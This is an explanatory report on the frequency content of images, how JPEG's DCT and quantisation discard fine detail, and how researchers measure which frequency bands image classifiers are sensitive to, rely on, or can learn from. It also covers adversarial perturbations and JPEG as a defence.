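# Which image frequencies classifiers rely on, and what JPEG compression shows about the information they use

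## What are the frequency components of an image, and which of them does JPEG keep?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Almost every classifier in use today is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled pictures sets the network's millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training scores only the labels, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that helps predict them, including patterns that people hardly see.

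Every digital image is a sum of waves of brightness, which researchers can sort by spatial frequency, from broad gradients that cross the whole picture to ripples a pixel or two wide. A researcher can remove or alter the waves in one frequency range, run the classifier again and count the errors.

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, represents an image as nearly the same sum of waves. A JPEG encoder measures the strength of each wave in each small piece of the image. It stores the strengths precisely for the waves that matter to human viewers, and coarsely or not at all for the rest. Compressing test images therefore shows how much of the discarded detail a classifier needed. Compressing an image before classification may also remove an adversarial perturbation, a small change that an attacker computed to cause an error.

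### Waves, cycles and filters

In a square greyscale picture, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A frequency component of the picture is a single wave pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that shade smoothly into each other. It has a spacing, a direction, a strength and a phase, which fixes where the light stripes fall. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per image, the number of light-dark repeats from one side of the picture to the other. Many classifiers take pictures 224 pixels wide. At that size, a component at 2 cycles per image has light and dark stripes that are each 56 pixels wide. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so the finest vertical stripes possible, one light column then one dark, are at 112 cycles per image. The component at 0 cycles is the picture's average brightness.

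The Fourier transform finds the strength and phase of every component:

F(k, l) = Σx Σy I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(kx + ly)/N)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, k and l are the numbers of cycles across and down, and i is the square root of −1. The exponential combines a cosine wave and a sine wave. The formula multiplies the picture by this wave pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The sum is large if the picture and the pattern rise and fall together, and close to zero if they are unrelated. The magnitude |F(k, l)| is the component's amplitude, |F(k, l)|² is its power, and √(k² + l²) is its frequency, regardless of the stripes' direction.

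A similar inverse transform adds the waves back up and recovers every pixel exactly, so the transform itself loses nothing. It also preserves energy, meaning the sum of the squared amplitudes equals the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant. Deleting components that hold 3% of the power therefore produces squared differences between old and new pixels that add up to 3% of the sum of the original squared pixel values.

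A low-pass filter sets F(k, l) to zero for every component above a chosen cut-off frequency, then runs the inverse transform to produce a blurred image. A high-pass filter removes the components below the cut-off, leaving thin outlines and texture on a flat grey background. If both filters use the same cut-off, their outputs add up to the original image. A band-pass filter keeps only the components between two cut-offs, which are often an octave (a doubling of frequency) apart, such as 28 and 56 cycles per image.

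Researchers have no agreed cut-offs between low, middle and high frequencies, and the same number means different things at different image sizes. A pattern with 14 cycles per image is close to the finest possible in a 32-pixel image, where the limit is 16, but fairly broad in a 224-pixel image. A claim about "high frequencies" is therefore hard to use unless it includes the cut-off.

### Why the power of natural images falls with frequency

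In photographs, low-frequency components are much stronger than high-frequency ones. Power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f², so each doubling of frequency cuts a component's power to a quarter and its amplitude to a half. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a typical measurement, on 128 × 128-pixel patches from random places in the van Hateren collection, a standard set of outdoor photographs. The power spectrum, averaged over patches and directions, formed a straight line with a slope near −2 on logarithmic axes, over more than a tenfold range of frequency. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) describes the same analysis of one photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, cut into fifteen patches of 512 × 512 pixels, with an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the first reports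 of this 1/f² pattern to 1987.

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, such as a wall or a patch of sky, so they have similar brightness. This slow change from pixel to pixel means strong low frequencies. It explains why strength falls as frequency rises, but not why it falls in this particular way.

With an exponent of 2, every octave has the same total power. The components between f and 2f fill a ring in the plane of k and l. The ring's area, 3πf², grows as f², while the power per component falls as 1/f², so the total does not depend on f. (In symbols, the integral of c/r² · 2πr dr from f to 2f is 2πc · ln 2.) If we photograph the same scene from twice as far away, every object shrinks to half its width and every pattern moves up one octave, but the spectrum keeps its shape because all octaves hold equal power. *Pattern theory* generalizes this to the hypothesis that shifting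 or rescaling natural images does not change their statistics, and reports that many quite different tests have supported it.

*Cloud Diffusion Part 1* explains the power-law spectrum of photographs by treating a photograph as a collage of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law, with many small objects for each large one and the same proportion at every scale. Another possible cause is occlusion, where near objects hide far ones. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) separates the two by calculation, using a model that scatters flat "leaves" over an image and makes them either opaque or see-through. Opaque leaves of a single size gave an oscillating spectrum that did not follow a power law. Leaves with power-law sizes gave a power-law spectrum whether they were opaque or see-through, and opacity changed it only by a constant factor. The sizes therefore seem the likelier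 cause. Mammograms are consistent with this, since they also have power-law spectra even though the tissues in them overlap without hiding each other.

Each octave of frequency holds about the same total power in a photograph. The octave from 56 to 112 cycles per image, for example, holds about as much power as the octave from 7 to 14, but has 64 times as many components. Individual high-frequency components are therefore weak, even though together they hold substantial power. A single component at 100 cycles per image has some 10,000 times less power than one at 1 cycle.

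Power is also an unreliable measure of what an image shows. The fifteen Okavango patches show different things but have nearly the same power spectrum, which *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* describes as a weakness of the whole method. A power spectrum leaves out phase, which determines where the edges are. A frequency band can therefore have little power and still contain the information that distinguishes two breeds of dog.

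### The JPEG procedure

JPEG is a form of transform coding, which rewrites a signal as components and stores the important ones more precisely. This works well for photographs because their spectrum is steep, so a few low-frequency numbers usually describe most of the content in a small piece of the image.

JPEG is named after the Joint Photographic Experts Group, a committee that formed in 1986. *JPEG-1 standard 25 years* (Hudson, Léger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the committee wanted to send a television picture of 720 × 576 pixels over a digital telephone line in 6 seconds. Uncompressed, the picture took up 828 kilobytes and needed over 104 seconds, so the target required compression of about 16 to 1. People judged the candidate methods by eye on studio monitors. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published the resulting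 standard as *Information technology* (1992) and still lists it as in force.

A JPEG encoder normally starts by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values, which tend to rise and fall together, into one luminance value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two chrominance values, Cb and Cr. Y gives a grey version of the picture, while Cb and Cr record how far the colour leans towards blue and towards red. Human eyes see less fine detail in colour than in brightness, so the encoder can average the chrominance over squares of 2 × 2 pixels. This reduces the stored values from three per pixel to one and a half before any frequency analysis begins. Hudson and colleagues explain that the standard recommends the conversion and the reduced colour resolution for some kinds of image but requires neither. Both are common in practice. The widely used open-source library libjpeg-turbo applies the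 2 × 2 averaging to ordinary colour pictures by default, as set in its file *jcparam.c*.

The encoder then splits each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value, so the values range from −128 to 127. A luminance channel 224 pixels wide has 28 blocks per row. Hudson and colleagues think 16 × 16 blocks would probably have been better for today's large pictures, but the computers of the late 1980s could not have handled them.

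Each block now goes through the discrete cosine transform (DCT). ITU defines it as

S(v, u) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σx Σy s(y, x) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where s(y, x) is the value in row y and column x, both sums run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other index. As with the Fourier transform, the formula multiplies the block by one wave pattern and adds up the products. There are 64 patterns, one for each pair of u (frequency across) and v (frequency down), and so 64 coefficients for 64 pixels. S(0, 0), the DC coefficient, is eight times the block's average. The other 63 have the name AC coefficients; both names are relics of electrical engineering.

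JPEG uses cosines alone because they avoid artificial jumps in brightness at the edges of a block. The Fourier transform treats a block as if copies of it lay side by side. If the block is dark on the left and light on the right, the brightness jumps at each seam between copies, and representing that jump requires high frequencies. The DCT in effect mirrors the block at its edges, so the seams match and a smooth block needs only a few low-frequency coefficients.

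The pattern with index u completes u/2 cycles in 8 pixels, or 14u cycles across a 224-pixel image. So u = 2 corresponds to 28 cycles per image, u = 4 to 56 and u = 7 to 98. These values are approximate because a block is too small to measure frequency precisely. The DC coefficients, which together form a 28 × 28 thumbnail of the image, contain most of the variation below about 14 cycles per image.

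Up to this point the encoder has lost some fine colour and otherwise nothing beyond tiny arithmetic errors. The main loss comes next. The quantisation table holds 64 step sizes Q(v, u), one per coefficient. The encoder divides each coefficient by its step and rounds to the nearest whole number, and a decoder multiplies the whole number by the step again:

stored value = round(S(v, u) / Q(v, u)), restored coefficient = stored value × Q(v, u)

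The restored coefficient can be wrong by up to half a step. A coefficient smaller than half a step becomes 0 and is gone. These are the steps for luminance in the table that most software starts from:

| v \ u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
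| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The steps generally grow from the top left of the table (broad patterns) to the bottom right (fine ones). The smallest, 10, is for a pattern of one cycle per block, and the largest, 121, is for a fine pattern that is not quite the finest. Most entries in the chrominance table are 99, so only the broadest colour patterns keep much precision.

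These numbers are based on human vision. ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), the annex to the standard that prints both tables, says that they rest on "psychovisual thresholding" and come from experiment. Psychovisual thresholding means finding how strong an error in each pattern has to be before a person notices it. Ahumada and Watson describe an experiment of this sort. Rounding one DCT coefficient in every block covers the picture with copies of that coefficient's wave pattern at random strengths, and they measured how easily people could detect such noise, for test patterns of three sizes. Thresholds like these depend on the screen and the viewer's distance from it.

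The committee did not make its quantization tables compulsory. ISO/IEC offers them as examples that may not suit a given application, and ITU specifies no default, so that each application can fit the quantization steps to its own images, displays and viewing conditions. However, Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* that most JPEG packages ship default tables and many vendors leave them unchanged.

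What users do change is the quality factor, usually a number from 1 to 100. It belongs to the software and not to the standard. The common rule, as libjpeg-turbo implements it, turns quality q into a percentage:

- below 50, the scale is 5000/q;
- from 50 upwards, the scale is 200 − 2q.

The encoder multiplies every step in the table by that percentage, rounds to a whole number and keeps the result between 1 and 255. Quality 50 gives the printed table, quality 25 doubles every step and quality 10 multiplies them by five. Quality 75, the library's default, halves them, and ISO/IEC says that pictures encoded with the halved tables are usually "nearly indistinguishable" from the source. At quality 100 the scale is 0 and the lower limit makes every step 1, so the encoder still rounds the coefficients to whole numbers. The quality setting is not a percentage of anything a viewer would recognise,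 and going from 10 to 20 halves the steps just as going from 50 to 75 does.

The last step is entropy coding, which packs the whole numbers into fewer bits without losing information. The encoder stores each DC value as the difference from the previous block's. It reads the other 63 values in a zig-zag from the top left corner of the block to the bottom right, roughly from low frequency to high. Most of the values for fine patterns are now 0, so the list tends to end in a long run of zeros, which the encoder replaces with a single end-of-block code. Common values get shorter codes than rare ones. A decoder reverses every step, but it cannot recover the averaged-out colour detail or whatever the rounding removed.

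### One block at quality 50

A small example shows how selective the rounding is. Its luminance block, after 128 is subtracted from every pixel, is a horizontal ramp plus a checkerboard. The ramp climbs from −35 to 35 in steps of 10 and is the same in every row, while the checkerboard alternately adds 4 and subtracts 4. The first row is then −31, −29, −11, −9, 9, 11, 29, 31 and the second is −39, −21, −19, −1, 1, 19, 21, 39. The block could show part of a softly shaded wall with a fine grain.

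The ramp does not change from row to row, so all its coefficients have v = 0. It is also antisymmetric about the middle of the block (the left half is the negative of the right half), which rules out the even values of u. That leaves four:

- S(0, 1) = −182.2
- S(0, 3) = −19.0
- S(0, 5) = −5.7
- S(0, 7) = −1.4

The checkerboard has 16 nonzero coefficients, where u and v are both odd. Most of it is in the finest cosine pattern, with S(7, 7) = 26.3, though it does not match any single pattern exactly. The next largest coefficients are S(5, 7) and S(7, 5), both 9.2.

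At quality 50, the encoder divides each coefficient by its step and rounds the result. The main ramp coefficient gives −182.2/11 = −16.6, which is stored as −17. The next, S(0, 3), gives −19.0/16 = −1.2, which is stored as −1. The remaining two ramp coefficients have steps of 40 and 61 and become 0. The checkerboard's largest coefficient is bigger than S(0, 3), but its step is 99, so it gives 26.3/99 = 0.27 and rounds to 0. The other fifteen checkerboard coefficients also round to 0. Only two of the block's 64 stored numbers are nonzero. In zig-zag order, they are 0, −17, four zeros, −1, and then 57 zeros that the end-of-block code covers.

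The decoder multiplies the rounded coefficients by their step sizes and gets −187 and −16. After the inverse DCT, every row is −35, −27, −16, −5, 5, 16, 27, 35. The ramp is within 2 grey levels of the original, but the checkerboard is gone. It made up only 3% of the block's total squared pixel values, and a viewer at a normal distance would probably not notice the loss.

The outcome depends heavily on the quality factor, as working the same block through at four settings shows:

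| Quality | Scale | S(0, 1) = −182.2 | S(0, 3) = −19.0 | S(7, 7) = 26.3 | Non-zero integers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 500% | step 55, stored −3 | step 80, stored 0 | step 255, stored 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 100% | step 11, stored −17 | step 16, stored −1 | step 99, stored 0 | 2 |
| 75 | 50% | step 6, stored −30 | step 8, stored −2 | step 50, stored 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0% | step 1, stored −182 | step 1, stored −19 | step 1, stored 26 | 20 |

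Quality 75 gives an odd result. The checkerboard coefficient is 26.3/50 = 0.53 steps, which rounds up to 1, and the decoder turns the 1 into 50. This nearly doubles the coefficient, while the fifteen others that kept the pattern even are lost. The pattern therefore swings by about 12 grey levels in the middle of the block, instead of 4, and almost vanishes in the corners. JPEG removes weak fine patterns, keeps strong ones and can exaggerate those just above half a step, so it is only roughly a low-pass filter, which would remove fine patterns whatever their strength.

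### The pictures that networks learn from

The quantization table that treats the grain on a wall as dispensable was designed for human eyes, and a classifier may need some of the detail the table discards. Qi, Chamain and Ding (2023), in *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification*, attribute this mismatch to JPEG's settings having been chosen through viewing tests with people. They looked for tables that serve a network better, as did Li, De Sa and Sampson (2020), in *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks*, and Luo and colleagues.

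Nearly all the large image collections consist of JPEG files, as Li and colleagues point out, which complicates the comparison between people and networks. ImageNet, the collection behind most research on classifiers, is one of them, with about 1.3 million training pictures and 50,000 test pictures in 1,000 categories. A network trained on ImageNet has therefore been trained only on compressed photographs, and an experimenter who compresses an ImageNet picture is compressing it for at least the second time. The experiment cannot measure the effect of losing information that the first compression already removed.

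Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking the large originals of a newer ImageNet test set, on average 1933 × 1592 pixels, and shrinking them to ordinary ImageNet size. Shrinking moves the old compression errors to higher frequencies and averages most of them out, so the result is a fairly good substitute for an uncompressed picture. Most studies skip this step. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two other collections used very often in this research, contain pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, sorted into 10 and 100 categories. Each picture is just four JPEG blocks wide, so the lowest horizontal cosine pattern in a block already corresponds to 2 cycles per image, where the limit is 16.

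### Networks, attacks and corruptions

Most image classifiers use one of two network designs. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often 3 × 3, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. These sums form new pictures, which the next layer processes in the same way, and after dozens of layers each output depends on a large part of the original. Even a single grid acts as a simple frequency filter. Nine equal weights blur the picture, while a positive centre with negative surroundings picks out fine detail. This report's most frequent example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

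A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. Every layer then mixes these lists by attention, which takes a weighted average over all patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content. Opposite corners of the picture can therefore influence each other in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network this takes many layers.

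Both designs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. For most pictures x that a network classifies correctly, there is a small change δ such that the network misclassifies x + δ, although a person sees no difference. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ. It usually limits each pixel separately, so a budget of 4/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 4 levels on the 0–255 scale. A common alternative limits the sum of the squared changes. The Fourier transform preserves that sum, so a change of a given amplitude uses the same amount of this budget at every frequency.

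The checkerboard in the worked block is as strong as a perturbation limit of 4/255 allows, and JPEG at quality 50 removed it. The intuition behind using JPEG as a defence is that it removes perturbations like this one. Within the same limit, an attacker could instead add 4 to every pixel in the left half of the block and subtract 4 from every pixel in the right half. This changes the main ramp coefficient from −182.2 to −153.2, so the encoder stores −14 instead of −17, and most of this broader perturbation remains after compression.

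Attackers do not draw perturbations by hand, of course. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs the loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of L, which tells for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss. PGD starts from zero or from random noise and repeats one update:

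δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L at x + δ), −ε, ε)

Each round moves every pixel by a small step α, for instance 1/255, in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and then clipping (the "projection") brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it. The usual number of rounds is ten to a hundred. The update rule doesn't specify any frequency, so whether the result is coarse or fine depends on the network's gradients.

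PGD in this form is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access and computes the perturbation on another network, hoping that it also fools the target. It often does, but less reliably, so surviving a transfer attack is much weaker evidence of safety than surviving a white-box one. If the network has a defence around it, it also matters whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. When the defence is JPEG, a naive PGD attack that computes gradients through the compression gets no useful gradient, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, as Luo and colleagues note. This doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker can get around the problem with either of two existing methods. To train their tables, Luo and colleagues replaced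 rounding with a smooth approximation, the rounded value plus the cube of the rounding error. Qi and colleagues treated rounding as if it changed nothing when computing gradients.

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Adversarial training is the most dependable known way to raise it. Each training step runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked pictures correctly. The goal is to find weights that minimise the average, over the training pictures, of the largest loss that any perturbation δ within the budget can cause. Training this way takes several times as much computation, because every attack requires several extra passes through the network, and it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures somewhat.

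Common corruptions are kinds of image damage that occur without an attacker, such as noise, blur, fog, changes of contrast and the artefacts of strong JPEG compression. The best-known test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 of them to the ImageNet test pictures at five strengths each. These corruptions affect different frequencies. Blur removes high frequencies, pixel noise adds power at all of them, and fog mostly alters the low ones, so a network can do well on one corruption and badly on another.

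## Which frequencies does a classifier respond to, and how is that measured?

Published studies describe image classifiers as biased towards high frequencies, towards low ones and towards the middle, sometimes on the same collection of pictures. Part of the trouble is that "the network uses this band" can mean three things, and each needs its own experiment:

- Sensitivity is how much a fixed model's output or error changes when an experimenter perturbs the band.
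- Reliance is how much accuracy a fixed model loses when the experimenter removes the band.
- Sufficiency is the accuracy a model reaches when it trains and tests on the band alone.

A fixed model is one that has finished training, so its weights no longer change.

### One model, three different scores

Suppose that every picture of a cat or a dog consists of just two waves, one broad and one fine, and that half the pictures show cats. In nine pictures out of ten the broad wave has strength 30 for a cat and 10 for a dog. In the tenth it is the wrong way round. The fine wave has strength 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog (the minus sign means that light and dark stripes have changed places), and it is right in eight pictures out of ten. A model computes

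score = (broad − 20) + 5 × fine

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The broad term is always 10 or −10 and the fine term 5 or −5, so the broad wave decides every answer and the model is right 90% of the time.

Adding one unit of the fine wave moves the score by 5, while adding one unit of the broad wave moves it by 1, so an attacker would choose the fine wave. Yet deleting the fine wave from every picture changes none of the model's answers. Deleting the broad wave changes the score to −20 plus or minus 5, so the model labels every picture a dog and accuracy drops to 50%. A new model trained on the fine wave alone would still get 80%.

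| | Broad wave | Fine wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (change in score per unit added) | 1 | 5 |
| Reliance (accuracy lost on removal) | 40 points | 0 points |
| Sufficiency (accuracy of a model trained on it alone) | 90% | 80% |

Removing the broad, low-frequency wave from the pictures lowers the original model's accuracy by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. A model trained without the wave can reach 80%, so the missing information accounts for only 10 of those points. The other 30 are lost because the original model was never trained on pictures without the wave and classifies them poorly.

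Real networks can also be most sensitive to frequencies that add little to their accuracy. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each label. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the version with a ResNet-50 as its image network had a sensitivity of 0.0747 in the high band (the top fifth of the frequency range), 0.0190 in the middle band and 0.0609 in the low band (the bottom quarter). But the low band alone gave 62.0% accuracy, while adding the middle band raised accuracy by 6.9 points and adding the high band raised it by only 1.4. On PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images, the model was over eight times as sensitive to the high band as to the low one, and adding the high band lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

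### Sensitivity: adding waves and taking gradients

The best-known picture of a network's sensitivity is the Fourier heat map, which Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, built as follows:

1. Choose one frequency and make an image U that contains only that wave, scaled to unit norm (the squares of its pixel values add up to 1).
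2. Multiply U by a fixed size v and by a random sign r, which is +1 or −1, and add it to a test picture X, separately in each colour channel. The perturbed picture is X + r·v·U.
3. Classify the perturbed test pictures and record the error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency, and show the error rates as colours on a square grid with the lowest frequency in the centre.

On CIFAR-10 the norm v was 4, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and each error rate came from 1,000 test pictures. On ImageNet v was 15.7, and each error rate came from the whole validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers usually test on. At these norms, a pixel typically changes by about 32 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. The waves are therefore much stronger than an adversarial perturbation with a budget of 4/255, though people can still recognise the pictures.

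Normally trained networks on both collections were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, classified 76% of unaltered pictures correctly. Some single waves at v = 15.7 pushed that below 30%, and some at v = 24 pushed it below 10%. (Training on noisy or adversarially perturbed pictures shrinks the sensitive region at high frequencies and enlarges it at the lowest ones.)

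On ImageNet, "all but the lowest" describes only part of the frequency range. The published map covers a 63 × 63 grid of frequencies, so it stops at 31 cycles per image in each direction, while a 224-pixel image can contain frequencies up to 112. Most of what other studies call high frequency is outside the map. The result also depends on using the same wave size v at every frequency. Amplitude in a photograph falls roughly as 1/f, so a wave of size v is about twenty times larger at 20 cycles than at 1 cycle, relative to what the image already contains at each frequency. If the added waves were scaled to match the image's own spectrum, the sensitivity would shift towards low frequencies.

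The mathematics of convolution gives a reason to expect classifiers to be sensitive to single waves. A convolution turns a wave into the same wave with a different strength, so a stack of convolutions with nothing in between amplifies some waves more than others. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) proves that the input change with the largest effect on such a stack is a single wave, if no layer shrinks the image and the image wraps around at its edges. Real networks have nonlinear steps between the convolutions, so the theorem is only suggestive for them.

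A heat map for one network takes about 100 million classifications on ImageNet, where the grid contains nearly 2,000 different waves. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) needed only one gradient per picture. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which PGD also uses, and compute its Fourier transform G. They prove that G is the gradient with respect to the picture's frequency components. The pixels are the inverse transform of the components, so the chain rule multiplies the pixel gradient by the conjugate transpose of that inverse transform. If the transform is scaled to preserve energy, this conjugate transpose is the forward transform.

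The sensitivity at k cycles per image is then the share of the gradient's power in the ring at distance k from zero frequency:

P(k) = (sum of |G(u, v)|² over the ring at distance k) / (sum of |G(u, v)|² over all frequencies except zero)

Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 pictures per collection. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on SVHN, whose images of house-number digits are also 32 × 32 pixels, were most sensitive to low ones. ImageNet networks responded to a wide range of frequencies with a peak in the middle, but this varied with the network's design. InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer was more sensitive to middle and high ones.

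These profiles are hard to interpret because rings at higher frequencies contain more components. A ring at 12 cycles has about six times as many as a ring at 2, so a network equally sensitive to every component would still show a profile that rises with frequency. The low-frequency peak on SVHN is therefore more informative than the high-frequency peak on CIFAR-10. Krishnamachari and colleagues also added single waves to the test pictures, as in a heat map, which avoids this problem. The CIFAR-10 network made most of its errors at medium to high frequencies, and the SVHN network made most of its errors at low to medium ones.

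Chang and colleagues measured sensitivity using differences between real photographs rather than gradients, which describe only very small changes, or single waves, which look nothing like those differences. They took two pictures from different classes and replaced one frequency band of the first with the same band of the second in small steps, leaving the other bands unchanged. They defined sensitivity as the total movement of the label's score over these steps, divided by the distance between the two pictures' versions of that band. They summarized the results as the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity, which they read as a measure of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions.

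After further training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.59 for CLIP's ResNet-50, 0.57 for its ResNet-101 and 3.18 for a vision transformer, which therefore leaned strongly towards low frequencies. Before that training, the ResNet-50 had been below 1 and the ResNet-101 above it, with ratios of 0.82 and 1.12 calculated from the sensitivities in the same paper. Smoothing the sharp bend in the ResNet-50's activation function (the nonlinear step after each layer) raised its ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. It seems better to treat such a ratio as a property of one trained network on one collection of images than as a trait of an architecture.

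Dividing by distance also explains how CLIP's ResNet-50 could be so sensitive to a band that barely affected its accuracy. The score changes a lot per unit of high-frequency difference, but two photographs differ much less in their high frequencies than in their low ones, so the total effect is small.

### Reliance: removing a band from the test pictures

Researchers were removing bands before they drew heat maps. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two altered versions of each collection. One was low-passed, with a cut-off of 11 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 and 4.25 on SVHN. For the other they deleted a random tenth of the components, the same ones in every picture. They tuned both filters so that people could still recognise the objects. Then they trained networks on each version and tested every network on all of them.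 These are the error rates of a 200-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Trained on | Normal test pictures | Low-passed | Randomly filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal pictures | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-passed | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

Removing everything above 11 cycles raised the normally trained network's error rate by 18 points. A network trained without those frequencies had an error rate of 7.07%, less than 2 points above the normal network's rate on unfiltered pictures. The fine detail therefore added little useful information, yet the normal network depended on it. A 92-layer network behaved almost identically. The effect was smaller on SVHN, where the error rate rose from 1.88% to 8.31%.

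Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn surface statistics of their training pictures rather than high-level concepts. The table shows that a network comes to depend on the spectrum of its training pictures, but it is less clear that the normal network used the fine patterns to tell the classes apart. Filtering removes information, but it also produces pictures unlike any in the training set, as with the cat-and-dog pictures without a broad wave. The randomly filtered column suggests the second effect, since deleting one component in ten, from anywhere in the spectrum, doubled the errors. The last row shows that the dependence is avoidable, because one network can handle all three kinds of picture with hardly any loss of accuracy.

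With harsher filters, a network trained on unfiltered pictures loses far more accuracy than one trained with the filter in place. Krishnamachari and colleagues low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 test pictures for a normally trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 78.1% with a cut-off of 11 cycles, 24.9% with 7 and 18.6% with 5. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a low-pass filter that let through at most 7 cycles in each direction, and it reached 92.4%. The networks differ in design and the filters in shape (a disc and a square), but these differences can hardly explain the 67-point gap at a cut-off of 7. Compressing test pictures with JPEG for a fixed network is also a removal experiment, while retraining the network on compressed pictures tests whether the remaining information is sufficient for classification.

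In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) removed one frequency band at a time, whereas a low-pass filter removes everything above its cut-off. They divided the spectrum into rings that each hold the same share of the dataset's energy, while earlier studies had picked bands by eye. They used five rings of 20% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten rings of 10% for ImageNet animals and for faces, both at 160 × 160 pixels. They kept the average brightness because removing it severely distorts a picture. They then measured how much removing each ring lowered the accuracy of three families of convolutional networks.

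On the 32-pixel images, the middle and upper rings mattered most (the second and third on SVHN, the third and fourth on CIFAR-10). On the 160-pixel images, the lower rings generally mattered most. Depth and architecture had little effect on the shape of the curves. Abello and colleagues were testing the popular idea that networks rely on high-frequency patterns people do not notice. They trace this idea to Jo and Bengio and to later work such as that of Wang and colleagues (2020). They found "no clear-cut evidence" either way and suspected that the data matter more than the model.

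Accuracy is a coarse measure for such experiments because it changes only when the network's top answer changes. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of networks for scientific images, removes seven octaves, centred at 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and compares the predicted probabilities before and after. This comparison also detects when a network becomes much less certain but still gives the right label.

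Redundancy is a harder problem. If two bands carry the same clue, removing only one doesn't hurt the network's performance, so a removal test rates both as useless. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) addresses this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, which here are the bands. The method runs the network on every possible combination of bands and credits each band with its average contribution, so that the credits add up to the total. With M bands there are 2^M combinations, which limits how many bands the method can use. It also runs the network on many strange images, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains.

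### Sufficiency: training on one band alone

Yin and colleagues studied what information a frequency band contains by training and testing networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures. The networks still classified more than 30% of the pictures correctly when low-pass filtering left only blobs of colour, and more than 50% when high-pass filtering left the pictures nearly invisible to people. Guessing among the 1,000 categories would give 0.1%.

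The two figures can't be used to rank the bands, because the filters were not matched in severity. In fact, Yin and colleagues report that accuracy falls much faster as low frequencies are removed than as high ones are. With one of their milder filters, a ResNet-50 that received only frequencies up to 22 cycles per image in each direction, about 4% of all components, reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the same network on unfiltered images.

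Both high and low frequencies are informative on other tasks as well. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports on networks trained to identify which of three large datasets an image came from. With a cut-off of 40 cycles, accuracy was 79.2% for a network that saw only the higher frequencies and 70.4% for one that saw only the lower frequencies, compared with one third for guessing. Much of the evidence must therefore be present in both bands.

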